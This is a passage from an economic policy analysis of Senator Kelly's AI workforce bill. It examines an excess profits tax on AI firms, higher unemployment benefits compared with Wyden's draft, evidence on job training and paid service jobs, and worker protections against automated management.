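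Profits above normal are also hard to forecast. When Congress taxed windfall profits from crude oil in 1980, official projections put the gross revenue at $393 billion over about a decade. Oil prices then fell instead of rising, and the tax raised about $80 billion before Congress repealed it in 1988. That tax applied to the price of each barrel, not to profit, but its revenue depended on a boom continuing, as revenue from Kelly's tax would.

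### The effect on investment

The standard objection to taxing AI companies is that they will invest less. Michel, a tax analyst at the Cato Institute, argues in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that taxes on chips, power and data centers build up from one stage of production to the next. He adds that most of the taxable inputs to AI are capital.

An excess profits tax largely avoids this problem. In theory, it does not discourage investment if it falls only on true excess profit. Suppose investors need a return of 10 percent to build a data center, and the government takes 30 percent of anything they earn above that. A data center that returns 15 percent still returns 13.5 percent after tax, so they build it. One that returns exactly 10 percent owes nothing, so they build that too. They would reject one that returns 8 percent with or without the tax.

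The companies would also find this tax harder to pass on to customers than the other two. If a company already charges the most profitable price, raising it would reduce profit both before and after tax. Shareholders would bear most of the cost, at least in the short run.

This argument works only for the capital method. If the tax uses past profits, everything a company earns from a new investment counts as excess, including the normal return. A company that spent $100 billion on data centers and earned an extra $10 billion a year would owe $3 billion in tax, leaving a return of 7 percent. If its investors needed 10 percent, it wouldn't build the data centers. The past-profits method is therefore worse for investment, especially by fast-growing companies, though it is easier to administer.

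Even the capital method can discourage risky projects. Suppose a developer can spend $10 billion on a model that has a one in four chance of bringing in $50 billion and otherwise brings in nothing. On average the model brings in $12.5 billion, for an expected profit of $2.5 billion. If it succeeds, the developer makes $40 billion, of which $1 billion is the normal return, and owes 30 percent of the other $39 billion, or $11.7 billion. The chance of owing this is one in four, so the expected tax is about $2.9 billion. That is more than the expected profit, so a developer that cared only about the average result would drop the project.

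The tax causes this problem because the government takes a share of the gains without sharing the losses. If it also paid the developer 30 percent of the shortfall when the model failed, the expected tax would fall to $450 million, and the project would still be worth doing. Congress rarely reimburses companies for losses, but a large company gets much the same benefit by deducting the shortfall from its other excess profits. The tax could therefore give Alphabet an advantage over a start-up attempting the same project, unless the start-up is exempt.

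Investors also have to believe that the rules will last. Britain introduced its North Sea surcharge in 2022 at 25 percent and planned to end it by 2025. It then raised the rate to 35 percent and later 38 percent, and extended the surcharge to 2030. A company deciding whether to build a data center meant to last twenty years will consider the tax Congress might pass next as well as the one in Kelly's bill.

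The Tax Foundation, which opposes special taxes on AI, accepts part of the case for taxing profits. Leddy quotes three of its analysts, including Lautz, who had moved there by August, as writing that "taxing resulting profits is better suited to capturing the economic gains from AI" without harming US competitiveness. They were arguing against proposals to end a data center tax break that lets companies deduct equipment costs immediately. Their argument supports the ordinary corporate income tax more than a new tax on a few companies, but it also suggests that Kelly's third tax would do less damage than a tax on computing power.

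ITEP would also start with the ordinary taxes, but it wants Congress to strengthen them. It argues that corporate and personal income taxes would need reform even without AI, and that AI makes reform more urgent. Leddy says its proposals include acting against offshore tax havens and changing the deductions for equipment so that the tax code treats investment in automation and spending on labor about equally.

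The $75 billion in tax breaks that the five companies received in 2025 is as much as the excess profits tax would raise in the high case. Congress couldn't recover all of it every year, because some of the breaks only postpone tax. A company that deducts the full cost of its chips now can't deduct it again later. Reducing the breaks would make some data centers less profitable to build, so the objection about investment would still apply. But Congress could reduce them without defining an AI firm or a normal profit, and could still reserve the money for displaced workers.

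## Higher unemployment benefits

Unemployment benefits would probably be the AI Horizon Fund's largest expense. The bill would raise them to at least 75 percent of a worker's former wage for 26 weeks. In Arizona, Kelly's home state, someone who earned $1,200 a week would get almost three times the current benefit.

### How unemployment insurance works now

Unemployment insurance replaces part of the wages of people who lose a job through no fault of their own, for a limited time while they look for another. Congress created the system in 1935 but left each state to handle claims, set benefits and tax employers to pay for them. The federal government pays for administration and sets some conditions. An employer that lays off workers generally pays a higher tax rate as more of them claim benefits.

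Arizona sets the weekly benefit at 4 percent of what a worker earned in the best quarter of their "base period", which is usually the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. A quarter has 13 weeks, so this comes to 52 percent of the weekly wage. But Arizona caps the benefit at $320 a week, and anyone who earned more than about $615 a week hits the cap. A worker who earned $1,200 a week therefore has a replacement rate of 27 percent, and one who earned $4,000 has a rate of 8 percent. Mississippi's cap is $235, while Washington state's is above $1,100.

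Arizona pays unemployment benefits for up to 24 weeks, or 26 if the state's unemployment rate reaches 5 percent. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida and North Carolina can stop after 12. The National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, says a growing number of states are sharply cutting how many weeks they cover.

Many unemployed people get no benefits. To qualify in Arizona, a worker normally must have earned at least 390 times the hourly minimum wage in one quarter (about $5,900 in 2026), plus at least half that quarter's earnings in the rest of the base period. This rules out graduates who have never had a job. The system also excludes most gig workers and other self-employed people, and generally those who quit or were fired for misconduct. According to NELP, most jobless workers are ineligible. Others qualify but never apply, and in recent years fewer than a third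 of unemployed Americans have received benefits.

### What the bill would change

Roll Call mentions no cap on the new benefit. The bill would at least have to override the states' caps, because otherwise the Arizona worker who earned $1,200 would still get $320. With no cap, a software developer who earned $4,000 a week would get $3,000, or $78,000 over 26 weeks. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are well paid, so much of the money could go to people with savings. A reasonable cap would prevent that without hurting workers on ordinary wages.

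The benefit would probably cover everyone who qualifies for unemployment insurance, whatever the reason for the layoff. Kelly's roadmap had placed "more generous unemployment insurance" inside an economic adjustment program for workers displaced by AI, which suggests a narrower group, but Roll Call mentions no such restriction in the bill. Al Sharpton's endorsement, published by Senator Kelly's office (2026), refers to people who lose employment "through no fault of their own", the usual test for unemployment insurance.

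Covering everyone costs more, but laid-off workers don't have to prove that AI was the cause, which even their employers may not know. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to labor unions, warns in *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* (2026) that it would be hard to decide who was eligible for a separate program for AI layoffs. Congress would also have to keep renewing the program.

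The states would almost certainly handle the claims. Kelly could require them to pay the higher benefit themselves or have the fund pay the difference. Making the fund pay fits his promise that technology companies will bear the cost. However, unemployment taxes would then not fund the increase, so an employer that laid people off would help pay for it only if it owed one of the three new taxes.

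Paying a percentage can also be difficult. In March 2020, Congress wanted to replace the full wages of people who lost work in the pandemic, but many states' computers could not calculate a different supplement for each worker. Congress therefore settled on a flat $600 a week for everyone. States have since had more than six years to improve their systems, but not all have finished.

### What $30 billion would buy

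The table compares what Arizona would pay the worker who earned $1,200 a week with what she would get under the bill, if she claimed for 26 weeks in both cases.

| | Per week | Over 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona's present benefit | $320 | $8,320 |
| Benefit under the bill | $900 | $23,400 |
| Difference | $580 | $15,080 |

The $30 billion start-up appropriation would cover about 2 million such claimants if the fund paid only the difference, or about 1.3 million if it paid the whole $900.

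Most people don't claim for the full 26 weeks. At 15 weeks, close to the national average, the difference is $8,700 per person, and the appropriation would cover about 3.4 million people. It would cover more people in states with higher benefits, since the fund would have less to add for each person.

The national cost would still be high. States have recently paid around $35 billion a year in regular benefits, which replace roughly 40 percent of claimants' wages on average. Raising that to 75 percent would cost about $30 billion more each year, even if nobody stayed on benefits longer. The whole appropriation would therefore cover the increase for about a year, leaving nothing for training or paid service jobs. If the three taxes raised only $12 billion a year, the low case in the earlier estimate, they would cover less than half of the increase. In a recession the cost could easily double,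 as spending on regular benefits did between 2007 and 2009.

### What happened when benefits rose in 2020 and 2021

The pandemic supplements are the best recent evidence on very generous benefits. The first, $600 a week, lasted from the end of March to the end of July 2020. Congress brought back a supplement of $300 a week in January 2021 and let it run until early September, but about half the states, including Arizona, dropped it in June or July.

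Because the first supplement was the same amount for everyone, many low-paid workers received more in benefits than they had earned at their old jobs. The economists Ganong, Noel and Vavra calculated that 76 percent of eligible workers could do so, and that the median replacement rate was 145 percent. Kelly proposes a much lower rate of 75 percent.

People did look for work less. Marinescu, Skandalis and Zhao found that a 10 percent increase in benefits reduced applications on the job site Glassdoor by 3.6 percent. But employers didn't advertise fewer jobs, and each job had so many applicants that the drop in applications probably left few jobs unfilled. Ganong, Noel, Vavra and two other colleagues later studied the bank records of people on benefits and found that the supplements greatly increased spending but had only a small effect on how quickly people found work.

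Some states ended the supplement early, which let economists study its effect in a stronger job market. Many of these states also ended pandemic benefits for gig workers and the long-term unemployed. In a working paper from August 2021, Coombs, Dube and colleagues compared people who had been on benefits in these states with similar people elsewhere. By early August, the cuts had reduced the share receiving benefits by 35 percentage points and raised the share with jobs by 4.4 points, or about one extra person in work for every eight who lost benefits. Average benefits fell by $278 a week, while earnings rose by only $14 and spending fell by $145.

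Holzer, Hubbard and Strain found a stronger effect in the government's household survey. They estimated that the rate at which unemployed people moved into jobs rose by about two thirds after states cut benefits. This is closer to the smaller figure than it seems, because two thirds of a low monthly rate is a modest number of people. Both studies indicate that benefits discourage some people from taking jobs, and more so when employers are hiring.

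The evidence on poverty is clearer. The Census Bureau estimated that unemployment benefits kept 5.5 million people out of poverty in 2020, by a measure that counts taxes and government aid. That total includes regular benefits as well as pandemic programs for people who normally wouldn't qualify, so the supplements account for only part of it.

### Why permanent displacement is different

The pandemic studies probably understate how much generous benefits could delay a return to work after permanent displacement. In April 2020 more than three quarters of unemployed Americans said their layoffs were temporary. A waiter whose restaurant had closed could live on benefits until it reopened and then return to his old job at his old wage. Searching harder would not have helped him much, since most other restaurants were closed too. A translator whose clients have switched to AI has no job to return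 to, so she is better off starting to learn other work early.

Older research found larger effects. Card, Johnston and colleagues studied benefits in Missouri from 2003 to 2013. Before the Great Recession, a 10 percent increase in benefits lengthened claims by about 3.5 percent. During the recession and its aftermath, the same increase lengthened them by 6.5 to 9 percent.

Arizona's increase from $320 to $900 would be far larger than any in that study. If the pre-recession relationship held for an increase this large, a 15-week claim would grow to about 21 and a half weeks. The extra cost per claimant would rise from $8,700 to about $14,550, and the $30 billion would cover about 2.1 million people instead of 3.4 million. If claims grew 1 percent longer for each 10 percent increase in benefits, which is closer to what economists found in the pandemic, the same claim would last less than 17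 weeks. Congress's estimators would have to choose a figure within this range.

Displaced workers also tend to earn less in their next job, and the pandemic studies offer little evidence on this. In a study of Pennsylvania in the 1980s, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found that long-serving workers who lost jobs at shrinking firms still earned about 25 percent less several years later than they otherwise would have. A loss of that size would reduce the Arizona worker's wage to $900 a week, the same as her benefit under the bill. She would take home about $69 a week less by working, because she would owe Social Security and Medicare taxes on her wages but not on her benefits.

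She would still have reasons to take the job, since it would last longer than 26 weeks and might lead to a better one. States also require claimants to look for work and accept suitable offers. The Trump administration wants to require more job searches each week, according to CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits*. But more applications won't help much if the jobs she is trained for no longer exist.

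Benefits can also give people time to find a job that uses more of their skills, instead of taking the first one offered because they need rent money. The evidence on whether this raises wages is mixed. In Austria, Nekoei and Weber found that nine more weeks of benefits raised wages in the next job by about 0.5 percent. In Germany, Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender found that longer benefits slightly lowered wages, perhaps because employers were wary of people who had been out of work for longer.

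Even at 75 percent, unemployment insurance would cover only part of what a displaced worker loses. Davis and von Wachter estimated that men who were let go in mass layoffs after several years in their jobs lost earnings equal to about 1.4 years of their old pay over the next two decades, even when unemployment was fairly low. For someone who had earned $1,200 a week, that loss is about $87,000, nearly four times the benefits the bill would provide over 26 weeks.

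### Senator Wyden's bill

On 23 October 2026, a month after Kelly introduced his bill, Wyden released the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. Wyden's bill would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, puts the trigger at an unemployment rate of 8.5 percent.

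Wyden would also raise the weekly benefit. His draft, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), would set it at 75 percent of average weekly earnings in the worker's best quarter, the same rate as in Kelly's bill. States would have to pay benefits for at least 26 weeks, even when the economy is strong. They could still cap the weekly benefit, but at no less than two thirds of the state's average weekly wage. Arizona's average is roughly $1,350, so its cap would have to rise from $320 to about $900.

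| | Arizona now | Kelly's bill | Wyden's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly benefit after earning $500 a week | $260 | $375 | $375 |
| After earning $1,200 | $320 | $900 | about $900 |
| After earning $4,000 | $320 | $3,000 if there is no cap | about $900 |
| Weeks in good times | 24 | 26 | 26 |
| Weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent | 26, plus any existing extension | 26, plus any existing extension | 52 |

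The draft leaves the states in charge but adds to the conditions a state must meet for its employers to get a credit against the federal unemployment tax. That tax is 6 percent of the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly pay, and the credit normally covers most of it. If Arizona refused to raise its benefits, its employers could pay $420 a worker each year instead of $42. States would have until January 2028 to comply. They would presumably pay for the higher regular benefits with their own taxes on employers, whereas Kelly would use the fund. Wyden would have the federal government pay the full cost of the extra weeks of benefits in a downturn, which it now usually shares with the states.

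Wyden's proposals would also cover more of the people whom unemployment insurance leaves out. States would have to count a worker's most recent completed quarter if she needed it to qualify, which would help people who had just started working. They could not turn someone away merely for seeking part-time work of at least 20 hours a week. A "jobseeker's allowance" would support those who still didn't qualify, including gig workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Blake reports that people displaced by technological change could get up to 26 additional weeks of support while they retrained. Providing this extra support would require determining why each person lost a job.

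With an automatic trigger, Congress would not have to pass an emergency law in every recession. Wyden had already proposed one in a 2025 bill as preparation for the next recession, according to a summary by Senator Bennet's office (2025). But national unemployment has reached the 8.5 percent trigger in only three downturns since 1980, and the rate in October 2026 was less than half of that. AI could eliminate most jobs in translation or customer service without bringing the national rate close to the trigger. If the rule worked state by state, as the existing program does, a state that depended heavily on those jobs might qualify sooner.

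### Higher or longer

Wyden and the Economic Policy Institute both want higher and longer benefits, but when a fund's money is limited, paying more each week means paying for fewer weeks. The $23,400 needed to pay one worker $900 a week for 26 weeks could instead pay her $450 a week for a year. If she found work after ten weeks, she would have received $9,000 from the higher benefit or $4,500 from the longer one. If she needed a year, she would receive $23,400 either way, but the higher benefit would run out after six months.

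A high benefit does most for the majority of claimants, who find work fairly quickly. It lets them pay the rent and keep up with their debts until then. A longer benefit helps fewer people, but they tend to be in more trouble because they have had more time to use up their savings. Kelly's bill would give them nothing more after 26 weeks. About 2 million Americans had already been unemployed longer than that in September, according to Brown (2026), in *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*.

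Using bank records, Ganong and Noel found that people's spending dropped sharply when their benefits ran out, even though they could have known the date in advance. The economists concluded that extending benefits protects people from sudden cuts in spending about four times as much as raising the weekly amount does. Their result is a strong argument for longer benefits in most states, but a weaker one in Arizona, where $320 a week may not cover the rent even in the first month.

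Longer benefits also keep some people out of work for longer. Missouri cut the maximum duration of its benefits by 16 weeks in 2011. Johnston and Mas estimated that each week cut shortened the average time without work by about a quarter of a week, or about four weeks for the full cut.

Because most people find work before their benefits run out, a small cut in the weekly amount can pay for a long extension. Suppose 100 people who each earned $1,200 a week collect benefits for an average of 15 weeks. Paying them 60 percent of their wages instead of 75 percent would save $180 per person per week, or $270,000 in total. If 30 of them were still out of work after 26 weeks, that money would pay each of them $720 a week for another 12.5 weeks. The extension would cost somewhat more in practice, since some people would take longer to find work.

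This would probably be a better use of the money for the permanent job losses that worry Kelly. A worker who has to change occupations is more likely than most to need benefits for longer than 26 weeks, and if they were 60 percent of her old wage, she would gain more by taking a lower-paid job. In Arizona she would still get more than twice the present maximum.

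## Training, paid service jobs and a say for workers

Unemployment benefits give displaced workers time to look for another occupation but don't train them for it. In the roadmap, Senator Mark Kelly proposed training for people at every stage of their careers, and the bill adds paid jobs for people who can't get a first job. Programs like these have a mixed record. The best have raised earnings by thousands of dollars a year, but they are small and choose their students carefully. In the largest recent trial of federal training money, the funding made no measurable difference.

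### What workers would be offered

Kelly wants different help for people entering the job market, people whose jobs are changing and people who have lost their jobs. He doesn't estimate what this help would cost. Statements of support published by his office indicate that the bill has largely similar provisions, covering apprentices, new and existing workers, and entrepreneurs. *Policies to Put Workers First in the AI Era* (2026), an invitation from the Economic Dignity Lab and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth to a discussion with Kelly, gives the bill's number as S.5518.

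| Proposal | Who would get the money | What the worker would get |
|---|---|---|
| Union and youth apprenticeships | Partnerships of unions, employers and schools | A paid job with training, then a credential |
| Community college courses | Colleges and their partners | A certificate, a degree or a short course |
| AI training at work | Employers | New skills without leaving the job |
| AI literacy courses and boot camps | Public job centers and state labor agencies | Practice with AI tools |
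| Individual training accounts | The worker, for an approved course | Tuition for an occupation in demand |
| Paid service jobs (bill only) | Organizations that run them | Wages, experience and a credential |
| Small-business support | Programs for entrepreneurs | Help starting or running a company |

An apprentice gets a job first and trains while working. In a typical union program for electricians, contractors pay the apprentice a wage that rises over about five years, and a fund run jointly by the union and the contractors pays for classes. Federal money could pay for more classrooms and instructors, but the program can't take more apprentices unless contractors have work for them.

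Kelly would expand individual training accounts, which work much like vouchers, under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal job training law. A worker picks an approved course, and the local workforce board pays the school. Employers would train people who keep their jobs, and the AI Horizon Fund could pay companies to do so. Some of that money would go to companies that would have taught their staff to use AI anyway.

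Kelly also wants training programs to share curricula and tests, so that an employer in Georgia would trust a certificate from Arizona. This would cost little and address a real problem. The United States has nearly 2 million credentials, according to *Reassurance on AI* in The Job, a newsletter on education and work, and hiring managers can know the value of only a few. Kelly suggests that data centers and their suppliers help decide what the programs teach. These companies know what skills they need now, but they have little reason to care whether the training is useful elsewhere.

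AI literacy is the least controversial item. Kelly wants Congress to require public job centers to teach it, and the Trump administration's Labor Department has already published a guide to AI literacy for workers, employers and schools. CHRO Association's *Congress, DOL Move Forward on White House AI Plan* also describes a free course called "Make America AI-Ready". A short course may not achieve much, though. Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing the Colorado Applied AI Workforce Initiative* (2026) warns that workers need more than a weekend crash course, including practice in choosing suitable tasks, protecting data and checking what the AI produces.

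The evidence is weakest for the support for small businesses. In a federal experiment called Project GATE, researchers randomly chose about half of more than 4,000 people who wanted to start or expand a business and offered them free business training and advice. Fairlie, Karlan and Zinman (2015) found that the help made unemployed people more likely to own a business in the short run, but they found no lasting effect on ownership or income.

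### The ten-day chip course

Kelly cites Quick Start, a ten-day course at the Maricopa community colleges in the Phoenix area, as an example of a program worth expanding. It prepares people with no experience for entry-level technician jobs in chip factories. Mesa Community College taught the first class in July 2022 with help from Intel, and two other Maricopa colleges later offered the course. Students attend for about four hours a day. They learn how factories make chips, practice with hand tools and put on the full-body suits that keep dust out of the clean rooms. At first, Arizona residents who finished the course and passed a certification test could get their $270 tuition back.

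Someone who can't afford to stop working could fit the two-week course around a job, which isn't possible with most degree courses. The course is also cheap, so a student who finds she dislikes working in clean rooms loses little more than two weeks.

Several hundred people finished Quick Start in its first two years. Kelly gives no figures for how many got jobs in the industry or what they earned, so it is hard to judge whether the program is a good example. Local chip makers have also been unreliable employers for beginners. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory by a year, and Intel cut hundreds of jobs in the area in 2024 and 2025. A Quick Start graduate looking for work then could have been competing with technicians with years of experience.

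Even a good placement rate would prove little about whether the course helped. If 60 of 100 graduates found factory jobs, some of them would have found one anyway, and nobody could say how many.

### What trials of job training have found

Researchers can solve this problem by using a lottery to decide which applicants get a place, then comparing the winners with the losers. They have tested the first three kinds of training in the table this way. For apprenticeships, the best figures come from a statistical comparison, which is less reliable.

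| Training | Study | Effect on earnings | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal training accounts | Lottery in 28 local areas | None detectable within 30 months | Usually several thousand dollars |
| WorkAdvance, for specific industries | Lottery among about 2,600 people | About 14 percent more in the second year | $5,200 to $6,700 |
| Year Up, for people aged 18 to 24 | Lottery among about 2,500 people | Roughly $7,000 to $8,000 more a year after the program | About $28,000, over half from employers |
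| Registered apprenticeships | Comparison of apprentices in ten states | About $6,600 more in the sixth year | About $700 of public money |

The trial of training accounts is the most relevant to Kelly's plan because he wants to expand these accounts. Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017) studied about 35,000 people who came to public job centers. Some could use only basic services such as job listings, some also got personal help from staff, and some could get money for training as well. Personal help raised earnings, but adding access to training money did not raise them further within the 30 months studied. This was partly because many people without access found other ways to pay for a course. Some trainees also spent much of that period in class, so a longer study might have shown better results for them.

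Kelly's roadmap mentions a Labor Department program that calls people on unemployment benefits in for a meeting, where staff check their eligibility and help with the job search. An earlier version in Nevada cost about $200 a person, and people assigned to it left benefits about three weeks sooner (Poe-Yamagata et al., 2011). For someone who can go back to the same kind of work, such help may be a better use of money than a training course.

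Programs that train people for particular industries have done much better. Organizations running them ask local employers what they need, screen applicants for motivation and basic skills, teach a specific occupation and help graduates get hired. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) reviewed trials of several such programs and found earnings gains of roughly 10 to 40 percent. The gains came mainly from graduates moving into better-paid occupations and industries, rather than from more of them having jobs.

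Results varied a lot even among the four organizations in the WorkAdvance trial. Per Scholas, which trains people in the Bronx for technology jobs, raised earnings by about a quarter in the second year, while another New York provider had no clear effect. Even if Congress pays for more places, it can't easily copy the staff and employer contacts that made the best provider effective. WorkAdvance also screened applicants and admitted only about one in five. A national program for displaced workers would have to take people whom these providers turn away, and they might gain less.

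Year Up offers six months of classes followed by a six-month internship at a large company. Fein and colleagues (2021) found that its effect on earnings lasted at least five years, which is rare for a job training program. At Year Up's cost per person, the fund's whole $30 billion start-up appropriation would train about 1.1 million people if employers paid nothing and none of the money went to unemployment benefits.

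On these figures, apprenticeships look like a bargain for taxpayers because employers pay most of the cost. Reed, Liu and colleagues (2012) compared people who stayed in their apprenticeships longer with similar people who left early. But people who stay in a demanding program for years might have done well anyway, so the true effect is probably smaller than this comparison suggests. Kelly calls the union apprenticeship model "proven", which is fair for its graduates but overstates the evidence for everyone who might start an apprenticeship, since well under half of American apprentices finish.

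### Why Trade Adjustment Assistance has a mixed record

The closest precedent for Kelly's plan is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 for workers who lost jobs to imports. It paid for retraining and up to about two and a half years of income support. Kelly says the program failed workers, but two good studies reach different conclusions about whether it did.

Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) compared participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. Participants earned much less in the first two years, mostly because they were in class. By the fourth year they were about as likely as the comparison group to have a job, but still earned about $3,300 less a year. Little more than a third of those who trained were working in the occupation they had trained for. A companion study estimated the program's net cost to society at about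 $54,000 per participant.

The economist Benjamin Hyman (2018) found a better way to choose the comparison group. To get into the program, groups of workers had to petition the Labor Department, where an investigator decided whether trade had caused their layoffs. Some investigators approved more petitions than others, and groups were assigned to them almost at random. Hyman could therefore compare workers who got in because their investigator was lenient with similar workers whose stricter investigator turned them down. Those who got in gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but over ten years they earned about $50,000 more in total. Their yearly advantage had largely disappeared by the end of the decade.

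The studies disagree partly because they used different comparison groups. Import competition often closes a factory for good and damages the surrounding town, so participants may have been worse off than the typical person on unemployment benefits in ways the first study couldn't measure. Hyman's comparison avoids most of this problem because every worker in it had petitioned over trade. Timing also matters, because many participants in the first study finished their courses around 2008, when few employers were hiring, and four years is a short time to recover the cost of long training. Hyman's evidence is stronger and suggests that Kelly is too critical of the program.

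Kelly's criticism of how the program worked is better founded. Workers had to lose their jobs, or be about to, and then wait for an investigator's decision. The investigator could look at import figures, but there is nothing comparable for AI. Kelly wants help to reach people earlier and says they need more advance notice of layoffs, though he doesn't say how much. Federal law generally requires 60 days' notice, which is enough time for Quick Start but not for a nursing degree, and the requirement covers only plant closings and mass layoffs by employers with at least 100 workers.

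### Training for jobs that may not last

An obvious objection is that nobody knows which jobs to train people for if AI keeps improving. In the 2010s, politicians and charities urged people to learn to code, and software development is now one of the occupations most exposed to AI. Per Scholas and Year Up, which did so well in the trials, prepared many of their students for IT support and office work. Their results come from a time when AI could do little of that work.

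How long a job lasts matters because training takes time to pay for itself. The Year Up training program costs about $28,000 per participant and raises earnings by perhaps $7,500 a year, so it takes almost four years to break even. If AI takes over a graduate's job after two years, the training will have cost more than it added to earnings, and the graduate will have to start again.

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) tested part of this objection with records from more than 1.6 million periods of participation in federal job training programs between 2012 and 2023. They compared people who trained with similar people who only got help looking for work. Workers from AI-exposed occupations gained from training, though about a quarter less than other workers did. But those who trained for jobs that involve a lot of AI gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training, which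 is a reason to be careful with AI boot camps. The gains came mostly from the later years, when employers were short of staff, so the study is weaker evidence about a period of widespread displacement.

One reply from supporters of training is that AI will mostly change what people do at work. At a Senate hearing on 29 July 2026, lawmakers and witnesses broadly agreed that changes in tasks and skills were the most likely immediate effect, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Aims to Map AI’s Impact on US Workforce*. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reported the same view from experts. If they are right, most people need to learn new parts of a job they already have, which is easier than choosing a new one. But changed tasks can still mean fewer jobs. If six people with AI can handle all the claims at an insurance office that employs ten, teaching all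 ten to use it won't save the other four jobs.

Another reply is that employers can make the forecasts. A contractor that takes on an apprentice for five years risks its own money on the forecast that it will need an electrician. That forecast can be wrong, but it is probably better informed than one by a college or a federal agency. This safeguard fails when employers are unsure about AI themselves and stop taking apprentices.

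Rachel Lipson, a former Biden administration adviser on the CHIPS Act, argues that better links between education and work are worth having whether or not AI causes a jobs crisis. Fain (2026), in *No-Regrets Bets*, describes Lipson's paper on early careers, in which she accepts that the evidence on AI's role is inconclusive. Her argument holds for cheap reforms such as shared credentials, but it is weaker for a multibillion-dollar training program, because Congress would regret spending that much on courses that didn't help.

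Lipson more usefully asks why young people aren't getting hired. They may lack skills, they may not be finding the employers who want them, there may be too few entry-level jobs, or they may cost more than they produce at first. Training can solve only the first problem and perhaps part of the last. If there are too few jobs, a trained applicant may take one that an untrained applicant would have had.

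Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied an intensive job-search program for unemployed, college-educated young people in 235 local areas of France. They used a lottery to vary both who got help and how many people in each area got it. Those who got help found stable jobs faster, but part of their gain came at the expense of job seekers in the same areas who got none. The program offered counseling, but a training course could also displace other job seekers. An ordinary trial would miss this displacement, or even count the losses of those who got no help as part of the program's benefit.

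To address the uncertainty, Kelly wants the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track the results of retraining, report AI-driven changes in real time and update the occupational categories that determine which courses can get public money. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in December 2025, has similar aims. The draft published as Senator Hassan's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* covers occupational forecasts and ways to make training grants more effective. Forecasts would help colleges avoid obvious mistakes, but a forecaster in 2020 would have had little chance of predicting how AI would change programming by 2026.

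### Paid service jobs

If there are too few entry-level jobs, the government can pay for some. According to Roll Call, the bill would fund paid service that leads to careers in "jobs that rely on human judgment, trust, physical presence, communication, and relationship-based work". Like training people for a single occupation, this depends on predicting which jobs will last, but the prediction covers a wider range of work. A young person might spend a year as a classroom aide, a tutor or an assistant in a nursing home, and leave with a credential and a reference.

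The idea builds on AmeriCorps, the federal national service program, whose members get a modest living allowance and money toward education. In *The Solution to the AI Catch-22*, Sperling and Waldman (2026) see national service as the obvious remedy for the damage AI may do to young people's careers. Employers want experience, but AI is taking over the beginner's work that used to provide it. Sperling and Waldman cite a finding by Census Bureau economists that, after ChatGPT's release, graduates in the tenth of college majors most exposed to AI became less likely to find work at first.

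Britain has tried something similar. From 2009 to 2011, its Future Jobs Fund created about 105,000 temporary jobs, mostly for people aged 18 to 24 who had been out of work for months. Councils and charities employed many of them. The jobs lasted six months and paid at least the minimum wage, and the government contributed up to £6,500 for each. In 2012 the Department for Work and Pensions estimated that two years after starting, participants were 11 percentage points more likely to have an ordinary job than similar people who hadn't taken part. The department put the net benefit to society at about £7,750 per participant, though the government lost money. Places weren't assigned by lottery, so participants may have differed from the comparison group in ways that made the estimate too high.

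American results have been less encouraging. Price and colleagues (2011) used a lottery to study youth corps, which combine community service with education and job training, and found little effect on later employment. Many corps members had left school early, so a program for unemployed graduates might turn out differently. Participants would have a better chance of finding work if the organization offering the placement intended to hire afterward.

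If each year-long job cost $50,000 in wages, training and supervision, $1 billion would pay for 20,000 jobs. That would be a reasonable size for a test but small for a national remedy. The grants would also need rules, like those AmeriCorps has, to stop a school from replacing its regular aides with grant-funded ones.

Pay after the service ends is a harder problem. Many of the jobs least exposed to AI are in care work, and home health and personal care aides earned a median of about $34,900 a year in 2024, or $670 a week. Someone who had earned $1,200 a week would get more from the bill's unemployment benefit than from working as an aide. Nurses and teachers earn much more, but they need degrees and licenses, so a service year would have to count toward those to be worth much to a displaced office worker. The comparison is more favorable for a graduate with no job.

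### Bargaining, surveillance and automated management

Kelly also wants workers to have a say in how their employers use AI. He would use incentives to get employers to involve workers and unions in designing and introducing AI tools. He calls union bargaining power essential for workers to share in the gains from AI, and suggests that higher productivity might mean "reimagining what the work week looks like".

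In 2023 the Culinary Union, which represents hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas, won contract terms that give workers up to six months' notice of new technology, free training to use it, and severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service if the technology displaces them. Because the employer pays the severance, and only when it replaces someone, the contract discourages layoffs in a way the federal fund would not.

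Only about 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union, and membership is especially rare in software and other office jobs highly exposed to AI. Under federal labor law, a unionized employer generally has to bargain over how new technology affects its workers, but often not over whether to introduce it. Kelly's incentives might encourage companies to consult their staff, but a company that wants to shrink its workforce has little reason to consult the workers it plans to dismiss.

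Employers will use AI to supervise many workers before they use it to replace any. They use software to count keystrokes, track delivery drivers by camera and measure how long warehouse workers pause between packages. Under automated management, software also assigns shifts, rates performance or recommends dismissals. A system that records only delays might give a poor score to a nurse who spends an extra ten minutes calming a patient. Kelly calls for "clear guidance and guardrails" against intrusive surveillance and abusive automated management, but he doesn't say what employers would have to stop doing.

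Other governments have been more specific. Under a 2024 European Union directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone who works through a digital platform, such as a delivery rider. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. California's legislature passed a broader bill in 2025 that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying its restrictions were too broad.

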